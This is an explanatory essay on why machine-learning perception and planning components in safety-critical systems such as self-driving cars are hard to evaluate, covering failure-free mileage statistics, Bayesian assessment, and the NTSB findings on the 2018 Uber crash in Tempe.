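# Evaluating machine-learning components in safety-critical systems, and why evaluation limits their deployment

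## What has to be shown before a learned model is trusted with lives

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as a car, a train's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls, a radiation therapy machine or a reactor shutdown system. Engineers have become very good at building these systems. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, gives this figure and examines how safety-critical engineering changes when some components come from machine learning. The report covers the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and was supported by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder.

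Machine learning produces a program by fitting numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to data, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Cars, aircraft and robots use it mainly for perception and planning. A perception model turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as objects and their positions. A planning model chooses the machine's next movements, either from that description or directly from the sensor data. According to the National Academies committee, learning is by far the most successful way to build perception. In planning, engineers combine it with older control methods, and they usually train the learned part by trial and error in a simulator before moving it to a real machine.

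Before a learned model controls a vehicle, someone has to show that it will fail rarely enough, but there is no agreed way to do this.

### A pedestrian at night

When a self-driving car approaches a person who is about to cross an unlit road, its cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) take new readings many times a second. The perception model turns these readings into a list of objects, which might include a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and two metres to the right of the lane, with a confidence score. Another learned component predicts a set of paths the person might take or places they might go. The planning model then outputs a trajectory, which is the car's intended positions and speeds over the next few seconds, and a controller converts it into steering and braking.

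Errors can enter at each of these stages. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared eight detectors and found them biased against people in side view and people with their legs parallel. The side-view bias matters because a person crossing in front of a car is in side view. Hidden legs also hurt detection more than a hidden head or torso did. *NightSteps* (2026), a benchmark for predicting at night whether a pedestrian will cross, includes a case from Madrid that every model got wrong because none had information about the traffic light. A person stood still at the roadside and the models predicted no crossing, but the light turned green and the person walked. The planner can do harm even when the earlier stages work correctly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives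 the example of a car that brakes hard and causes the vehicle behind to hit it.

Safety engineers have terms for how a model's error can lead to an injury. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) takes them from ISO 21448, the international standard for vehicle hazards that arise without anything having broken. A triggering condition, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, activates a functional insufficiency, such as a detector that is weak on low contrast because its training images contained few such cases. This causes an output insufficiency (no pedestrian on the detector's list), which may lead to hazardous behaviour (the car keeps its speed).

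A detector's error may cause harm, but much depends on how the rest of the car responds to it. If the detector labels a pedestrian a cyclist, the planner will probably brake anyway. But a detector that finds the pedestrian in most frames can still cause trouble by losing them at a bad moment. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if the detector loses the pedestrian for half a second, the car travels about seven metres that it needed for braking.

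### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Conventional safety engineering follows the V-model. Down the left side of the V, engineers write requirements for the whole system and break them down until every component has its own specification. At the bottom they build the components. Up the right side they check each component, and then the assembled system, against what they wrote. Verification checks that something meets its written specification, while validation checks that it is safe and fit for its purpose in actual use. A brake controller can meet its specification and still be unfit for the road if the specification doesn't account for ice.

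Engineers verify ordinary code by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, searching the code for faults, and sometimes proving properties of it. They cannot trace requirements this way for a pedestrian detector, because nobody knows how to define, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a pedestrian. Developers instead supply a set of labelled images, which the National Academies committee treats as the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. For inputs not in the data, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will get an answer between their labels. Some learning algorithms have difficulty with this. For images, it is hard even to define "between", because in raw pixels every picture is far from every other.

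Inspecting the finished network does not help much, since engineers cannot identify gaps and mistakes from its parameters. The committee mentions a classifier that was supposed to tell bears from dogs but relied on the snow in the background. It could have scored well as long as the test pictures also showed bears in snow. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can perform equally well on the measure used in training and yet have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. An engineer therefore cannot use the score alone to decide which network to put in a car.

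So verification falls back on testing. The National Academies committee compared the best accuracy it cited on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition in photographs, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The best accuracy was 97.0 percent, which leaves an error rate of 3 percent, thirty million times the required one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because mislabeling a photograph is different from a system failure, and a single misread frame rarely kills anybody. The committee concluded that existing learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves, so the rest of the system has to, and that conclusion would hold even if the gap were much smaller. The system could use radar and lidar that still work when the camera fails, or a model whose uncertainty estimates are good enough for the car to slow down in time.

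Existing standards offer little guidance on how to check any of this. Many do not directly address machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

### The domain, and what happens outside the data

No test covers every situation, so evaluators have to state which conditions their evaluation covers. The car industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, speeds, weather and light. One domain could be freeways by day in good weather. The evaluation includes the pedestrian on the unlit road only if the developers put unlit roads in the domain. The car must also detect when it has left the domain. If it uses a learned model to do this, such as one that estimates fog from camera images, that check has an error rate too.

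Even inside the domain, the data that reach a model in use can differ from the data that its developers trained or tested it on. This difference is distribution shift, and the National Academies committee traced it to three sources:

- Data-to-real shift occurs when the training data cover part of the domain poorly. The developers allowed unlit roads, say, but recorded mostly lit ones.
- Sim-to-real shift occurs when developers train on simulated scenes, as they often must for situations that are rare and dangerous. Simulated darkness is not quite what a real camera records.
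- A change in the mix of situations raises the error rate because learning algorithms buy good overall scores by doing worse on rare cases. If a fleet that drove mainly by day starts to work after midnight, cases that were rare become common.

Distribution shift can also occur over time. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets do not contain electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Shift also affects planning and control models. The National Academies committee describes a learned controller for racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human pilots won easily after a small change to the track.

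It can be hard to tell whether a detector fails because the data has shifted or because the images are simply too difficult. *AegisBench* (2026) covers detectors used on search-and-rescue drones to find people, and their performance collapsed when the researchers artificially darkened the test images. A score of zero might mean that the detector had failed, or that the darkening had left nothing in the pixels to find. As a check, the researchers ran one detector on 300 real images taken at dusk or at night, and it failed on these too. However, these images showed city scenes under artificial light, with people of a different size from those in the training images, and the researchers attributed part of the failure to that mismatch. Anyone who tests the night-time pedestrian detector on borrowed data will face the same doubt about what caused a poor result.

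### Evaluating the model and evaluating the car

Most published evaluations test the model alone. The National Academies committee calls this learner-centric evaluation, or more plainly component evaluation, because it judges the learning algorithm by the model it produces. For example, researchers run a pedestrian detector on a fixed set of images and count the pedestrians it finds. Application-centric evaluation, or system evaluation, tests the whole machine, including the model, in the conditions where it will be used. For a car, this means measuring whether it hits pedestrians.

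The committee distinguished three qualities that either kind of evaluation might measure. Reliability is good performance under controlled and expected conditions, such as a dry, well-lit crossing. Robustness is continued good performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected, such as in drizzle or with a dirty lens. Resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unpredicted happens. Machine-learning researchers have worked mostly on the reliability of components and, more recently, on their robustness, while resilience is largely unaddressed. The committee found application-centric evaluation "largely a green field", with little in the research literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate a learned component inside a product.

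That is one of ten research gaps in the committee's agenda. Several others concern what goes into a model: tools for specifying and collecting data, benchmark datasets for safety-critical tasks, and learning algorithms that perform reliably across scenarios. Others concern trained models. Engineers need ways to tell whether a model relies on accidental correlations, explain why it gave a particular answer, represent its uncertainty about something as complex as a pedestrian's future path, and calibrate that uncertainty so that predictions made with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. The remaining gaps are in evaluation itself. Methods for proving properties of neural networks do not scale to the perception models now in use, and general performance scores are usually not enough to judge safety.

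### What a reliable evaluation must supply

Liu and colleagues write the quantity that matters as P(A) = E[P(A | x)], where A is a crash and x is a driving environment, sampled as often as it occurs in real traffic. This is the probability that the car crashes in each situation, multiplied by how often that situation occurs and summed over all situations. It is a failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile, per hour or per demand. An evaluation has to supply five things to estimate this rate well enough to rely on.

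1. A stated domain. Without one, nobody knows which situations belong in the sum. The statement will always be coarse, because the possible combinations of lighting, clothing, weather and road layout are practically endless, and so developers also need a way of collecting data that picks up the details they did not think to specify.

2. A measure related to harm. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 stand in the car's path in the dark. A detector that misses half of those 100 and nobody else has a miss rate of 0.5 percent, which sounds fine. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes the same complaint about a standard benchmark, which scores detectors on a subset of pedestrians called "reasonable". The paper proposes metrics that concentrate on people close to the vehicle, above all anyone standing directly in front of it.

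3. Coverage of rare events, meaning situations so infrequent that ordinary testing meets them seldom or never. Some of them nobody has thought of yet. Engineers can test whether a model notices novel objects, but only with novelties that they have already collected, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones to come. Unusual situations are also only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. A crash can be a rare event in a perfectly ordinary street.

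4. A failure rate with a confidence level. "No crashes during testing" is not a rate. "Fewer than one fatal crash in 100 million miles, with 95 percent confidence" is a claim that someone can check, although the mileage needed to support it by driving alone is enormous.

5. Validity after the model or the world changes. Developers retrain their models, and small changes can have large effects. In the *AegisBench* experiments, the researchers retrained detectors on darkened images and then tested them under 24 other kinds of degradation. One detector improved on average. Another lost more than 0.03 of its score in eight of the 24, so evidence gathered before the retraining no longer described it.

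These requirements are harder to meet together than separately. For example, a developer can estimate a failure rate precisely by testing in a narrow domain or by running a frozen version of the model for years, but either estimate provides little evidence about how often the next car it wants to sell will fail.

### The bottleneck claim

Many people who work on these systems think evaluation has become the bottleneck in deploying them, because developers can build perception and planning models faster than anyone can show that the models are safe enough. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system is considered safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that context. Engineers cannot derive that level from test data. The National Academies committee holds that setting it requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators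 and the public.

Sources differ in how strongly they claim that evaluation limits the deployment of learned models. The think tank New Lines Institute (2026) argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has sharply limited the technology's productive impact. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of AI methods for automated driving, limits the concern to the step at which the human driver is removed. Cars already recognise traffic signs with learned models, but the display only informs a driver who remains responsible, and missing validation becomes much more dangerous without that driver. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) comes closest to the claim, describing safety evaluation as "lagging behind the pace of AI innovation". However, it attributes the lag to fragmented efforts and to proprietary software that outsiders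 cannot examine, neither of which better statistics would fix.

Evidence of safety could lag far behind the models without limiting deployment if companies deploy anyway. The National Academies committee complained that systems were operating in public although nobody had ensured the properties that keep the public safe. Liu and colleagues call safety a critical barrier to the wide adoption of automated vehicles and find no systematic programme of third-party testing. They also report that Waymo, the robotaxi company, had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, and that only 13 percent of US drivers in a recent survey trusted riding in such a vehicle. Missing evidence may be keeping the cars out of other cities, but the models may also not be good enough for those places yet, or too few people may want to ride. A dispute over approval rules depends largely on which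 of these explanations is right.

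## How many failure-free miles would prove a car safe

The simplest way to find out how often a car crashes is to drive it and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how much driving this would take, using human drivers as the standard of comparison. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015 without a death. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 0.014 deaths, so human drivers would almost certainly have covered it without a death too.

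### Driving without a death

Suppose a car has a probability F of killing someone in any one mile. Its reliability, R, is the chance that it drives a mile without a death, or 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

Now let R be the lowest reliability that a tester would accept. A car worse than this has a chance below Rⁿ of completing n miles without a death. If the tester makes the drive long enough for Rⁿ to equal 5 percent, an unacceptable car would complete it less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95 percent confidence. In general, the confidence C that a deathless drive provides is

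C = 1 − Rⁿ

Rearranging gives Rⁿ = 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) = ln(1 − C), so the number of miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −3.00. Dividing the second logarithm by the first gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The same formula gives 64 million miles at 50 percent confidence, a level the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99 percent.

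A useful shortcut is that the mileage for 95 percent confidence is about three divided by the failure rate.

Kalra and Paddock call these figures a lower bound, because they apply only if nobody dies during the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance. If one person dies, the test can continue, but the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

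### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

A deathless drive shows only that the death rate is below some ceiling. To estimate the rate itself, a tester has to wait for deaths and count them. If x people die in n miles, the estimate is x/n. Chance makes such a count vary with a standard deviation of about √x, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side. The relative error is therefore 1.96√x / x, or 1.96/√x. For an estimate within 20 percent of the true rate, this must equal 0.2, which gives

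x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. No regulator would permit a test that required 96 deaths.

Most people want to know whether the car is safer than a human driver. Suppose its true death rate, λ₁, is 20 percent below the human rate, λ₀. Kalra and Paddock find that a tester would need about 5 billion miles to show the difference with 95 percent confidence, and even then would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting it. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the tester needs

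n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where 1.645 comes from the 95 percent confidence and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The answer is more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles.

The burden is much smaller for injuries and crashes. Human drivers have about 70 times as many reported injuries as deaths, so a tester needs about a seventieth of the miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures, all at 95 percent confidence, are these:

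| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a drive with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20 percent improvement on human drivers, with an 80 percent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

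A tester could measure crashes over 51 million miles and then estimate deaths from the number of crashes. Human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes, but an automated car might have a different ratio. It could avoid most parking scrapes and still occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian when driving at full speed.

The human rates are also uncertain. Drivers do not report every crash, and one estimate puts the true crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles, compared with the reported 190. The death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, and allowing for its uncertainty would increase the required mileage further.

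### The same arithmetic for aircraft

Aviation researchers had run into this problem more than two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Software doesn't wear out, but it can still have a failure rate, because its inputs come from the outside world more or less at random and occasionally one exposes a flaw.

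The NASA researchers took a typical requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A single unit on test would therefore run for 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 units the wait would be 114 years, but such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. By RAND's formula, 95 percent confidence would require testing for three times as long without a failure.

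Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one death per 3.7 million hours, so the aircraft requirement is roughly 2,700 times stricter. Commercial aircraft have still become extremely safe. Testers may be unable to show that a system has a low failure rate even when it does, so engineers have to rely on other evidence for the highest requirements.

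Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding the long test. One is to fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, and use it to predict how reliable the latest version is. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Flight software that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them, and the line, if extended, reaches that level after 23 fixes.

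However, the twenty-third and rarest bug would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data. For a slow system that received one input a minute, finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years with tests running at 1,000 times normal speed. Simulators that concentrate on dangerous moments can save more time, provided that the simulated world is accurate.

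Researchers have also applied growth models to cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fits them to 51 months of disengagements, when a human driver takes over from one of Waymo's test cars. The longer version, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), recommends the method for planning tests but not for safety decisions. A falling number of disengagements is a poor guide to deaths because it depends partly on how readily the human driver intervenes.

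Redundancy is the other way to avoid the long test. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version independently fails once in a million executions, the chance that at least two fail on the same execution is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. At one execution a second, the system's failure probability is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, although each version needed only moderate testing.

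The calculation is invalid if the versions share mistakes. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. To rule out shared failures, engineers have to measure how often two versions fail together, and show that this rate is as low as the one they were trying to avoid measuring. Butler and Finelli describe separate versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would predict. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

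John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same problems. A car that checks its camera with lidar could have a similar problem. The two sensors may break down independently, but detectors trained on similar scenes could both miss a person in an unusual posture.

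In lecture slides, Lorenzo Strigini (2021) described RAND's mileage result as "not news". He and Bev Littlewood, both software reliability researchers in London, had published a related argument in 1993 that failure-free testing alone cannot give confidence about a much longer period of future operation. For example, if an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees n miles without a failure, the chance that the next m miles will also be failure-free is n / (n + m). After 275 million failure-free miles, the chance of another 275 million is one half, and the chance of another 2.75 billion is 9 percent. A developer who wants more confidence than this needs evidence from outside the test.

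### What the mileage figures assume

RAND's formulas treat driving as a series of identical, independent trials, but real failures can cluster. A car that misreads a junction will probably misread it every time it passes, so a million miles on the same few streets are much weaker evidence than a million miles all over the country. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the assumption of independence by letting the chance of failure depend on whether the previous run failed. Zhao and colleagues accept the simpler model as an approximation in many practical cases, partly because it makes the size of the problem easy to see.

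The formulas also assume that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 on unlit roads at night. If 1 percent of its test miles are on such roads, its overall rate in testing is about 0.6, well below the human rate. If 10 percent of its miles in service are on such roads, the same car's rate is 1.45, which is worse than the human rate. More test miles of the same mix would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. A developer whose cars operate only in part of the road network should also compare them with human drivers on those roads. RAND used the average for all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, which have a death rate about 20 times the overall figure.

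A third assumption is that testers recognise failures when they happen. During tests, a safety driver may brake before the car hits anyone, and engineers then have to reconstruct what the car would have done. Even a complete count of failures may not record what kind each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that decides whether to override the car's planned movement. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, twice intervening needlessly and twice failing to intervene when it should have. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between these errors. The paper finds that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

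### What a justified prior belief saves

Zhao and colleagues object that RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the road test. The developer may have run extensive simulations, or installed a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge by starting with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updating it as the miles accumulate.

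Nobody can defend an exact probability for every possible failure rate, and when failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities chosen. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. It then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the lowest final confidence.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the assessor is 90 percent confident before the road test that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, but has no view on how the remaining 10 percent of the probability is distributed. If the test produces no deaths, the worst case puts the 90 percent exactly at the target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile and the 10 percent just above the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, where a car less safe than human drivers is hardest to detect.

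The number of miles then follows from the odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the car and wants to reach 95 percent, which is 19 to 1. The drive must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. A deathless mile is slightly more likely with the good car than with the bad one, and over n miles this multiplies the odds by e raised to the power (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n. So

n = ln(2.11) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

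That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, and the fleet of 100 cars could drive it in a little over three years. The comparison is not exact, because the two 95 percent figures mean different things. RAND's means that a car that falls short of the standard would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car meets the standard, given the prior.

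An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND requires. A death also reverses the saving in the 90 percent example, raising the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. After a death, the worst case is that the good cars are nearly perfect, which makes the death very strong evidence that this car is not one of them.

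Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the initial 90 percent. It is a strong claim to say, before a car has driven on a public road, that it is probably 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure partly on how often similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, turned out to be free of serious faults, but there are few such systems for driverless cars. The emergency-stop argument also has a gap, since the car can stop for a pedestrian only if something has detected one. If a learned model does the detecting, conventional verification of the brakes does not cover that model.

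Even a small doubt about the safety analysis can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) describes an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the chance of an accident per mission is one in 10 million, but thinks it could be one in 100 if the safety analysis is wrong. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10 percent doubt. Further safe operation reduces that doubt, so prior evidence and road testing work best together.

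A looser safety requirement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues' method requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles with a strong prior belief, and RAND's requires about 3,000.

### What a software release does to old miles

All these calculations apply to a single version of a car. Over the 12.5 years that RAND's fleet would need, a developer would release new software many times. On the strictest view, each release resets the count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the same software version throughout testing if the miles are to support a reliability claim. It says that reusing data from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because engineers cannot explain what has changed inside the component.

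This may be too strict if a simple, unchanged safety system prevents most accidents and the release changes only the components it checks. But counting all the old miles would be too generous, since retraining can make a model worse in some conditions, as it did in the *AegisBench* experiments.

Zhao and colleagues worked out an intermediate answer. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the assessor in the earlier example, and the developer then releases version B. How many deathless miles B needs depends on how confident the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

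- An assessor who is certain can count all of A's miles, and B needs none of its own.
- At 99 percent confidence, B needs about 19 million miles.
- At 80 percent confidence, B needs about 170 million miles.

The last figure is surprising, because version A needed only 69 million miles from the start. The difference arises because the assessor had a strong direct belief in A's safety, based on its design and checks, but in the example has only a weaker belief about B, that it is probably no worse than A. A developer who repeated the original checks on B could start with the stronger belief and would need fewer miles.

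More driving with version A does not always help either. Up to a point, A's miles are evidence that both versions are safe. Beyond that, they are mostly evidence that A is close to perfect, which makes it easier for B to be worse than A. The assessor's small doubt about B then becomes the main concern, and B needs more miles.

The choice between 99 and 80 percent confidence therefore makes a difference of about 150 million miles, and there is no standard method for deciding which is right for a retrained network. The same mathematics applies when the surroundings change but the software doesn't, and the comparison is then easier to justify. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in summer. Weather and traffic records can show that summer has fewer dangerous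 situations. In the paper's example, dangerous situations make up 9 percent of the total in summer, compared with 14 percent in winter, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car will be no less safe in summer. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Larger fleets and staged release

RAND assumed 100 test cars, a larger fleet than any it knew of at the time. A fleet of 2,000, driving just as continuously, would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. It would still need 20 years to measure the death rate to within 20 percent, and about 26 years to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement. A fleet that large would probably be a working taxi service, so the evidence would come after deployment, as Waymo's does now.

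Software releases limit how much evidence the larger fleet can gather about each version. If the developer released a new version every three months, each would drive about 110 million miles. That would be enough for the Bayesian assessor with a strong prior belief, provided nobody died, but much too little for RAND's simplest test.

A developer could instead start with a small service and expand it as safe miles accumulate. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) formalizes this approach mathematically. At each stage, the developer needs confidence only about the next stretch of driving, which is far easier to obtain than confidence about the car's whole future. Littlewood and Strigini's problem remains in a milder form.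 After 10 million miles without a serious crash, an assessor with no prior opinion can give a 91 percent chance of driving the next million without one. For the next 100 million miles, the chance is 9 percent. Expansion therefore has to be gradual unless the developer has strong evidence from elsewhere, and the people who share the road with the first cars face a risk that nobody has yet measured well.

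## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: why accuracy scores do not measure safety

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, and the system reported no faults during the trip. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the crash from the car's logs.

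### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own path, the planner changed the car's speed or steering.

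Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its past positions. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. This is what it did with Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary, outside the car's path |
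| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
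| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the lanes from left to right. A record of her positions would have shown this, but the software lost that record each time it reclassified her. Even when it kept one classification long enough to start a new record, it still predicted that she would travel along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to that class.

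Classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not consider jaywalking. Yet Uber's operators said they routinely met jaywalkers on the 11.2-mile test route, which its fleet had driven about 50,000 times, for a total of up to 560,000 miles.

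At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer to the right of the pedestrian, whom the software had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, her predicted path lay in the car's lane, and the car could no longer steer around her. Avoiding her now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

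The car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 metres during that second, slowing only slightly for a right turn it had already planned. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Since it could not, the software sounded its first alert and planned a gradual slowdown, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. (Early coverage, such as KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018), has slightly different times, six seconds and 1.3 seconds, because it used the preliminary findings.)

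### The operator and the missing backups

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

But the investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. People are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse at it as the automation fails less often. Yet Uber removed the second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash, and it rarely checked the videos of the remaining operators. It had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them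 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is decent evidence that Uber had fixed these faults, but we can learn little from it about faults that no crash had yet exposed.

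### What a detection score would have recorded

Researchers usually score a detector by comparing its output with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A detected box that matches a real object is a true positive, and one that matches nothing is a false positive. A real object without a matching box is a false negative. The two basic scores are

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

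recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Each box has a confidence score, so a developer can usually raise precision by accepting only boxes with high scores, but this lowers recall. Average precision combines the two measures over all possible confidence cut-offs.

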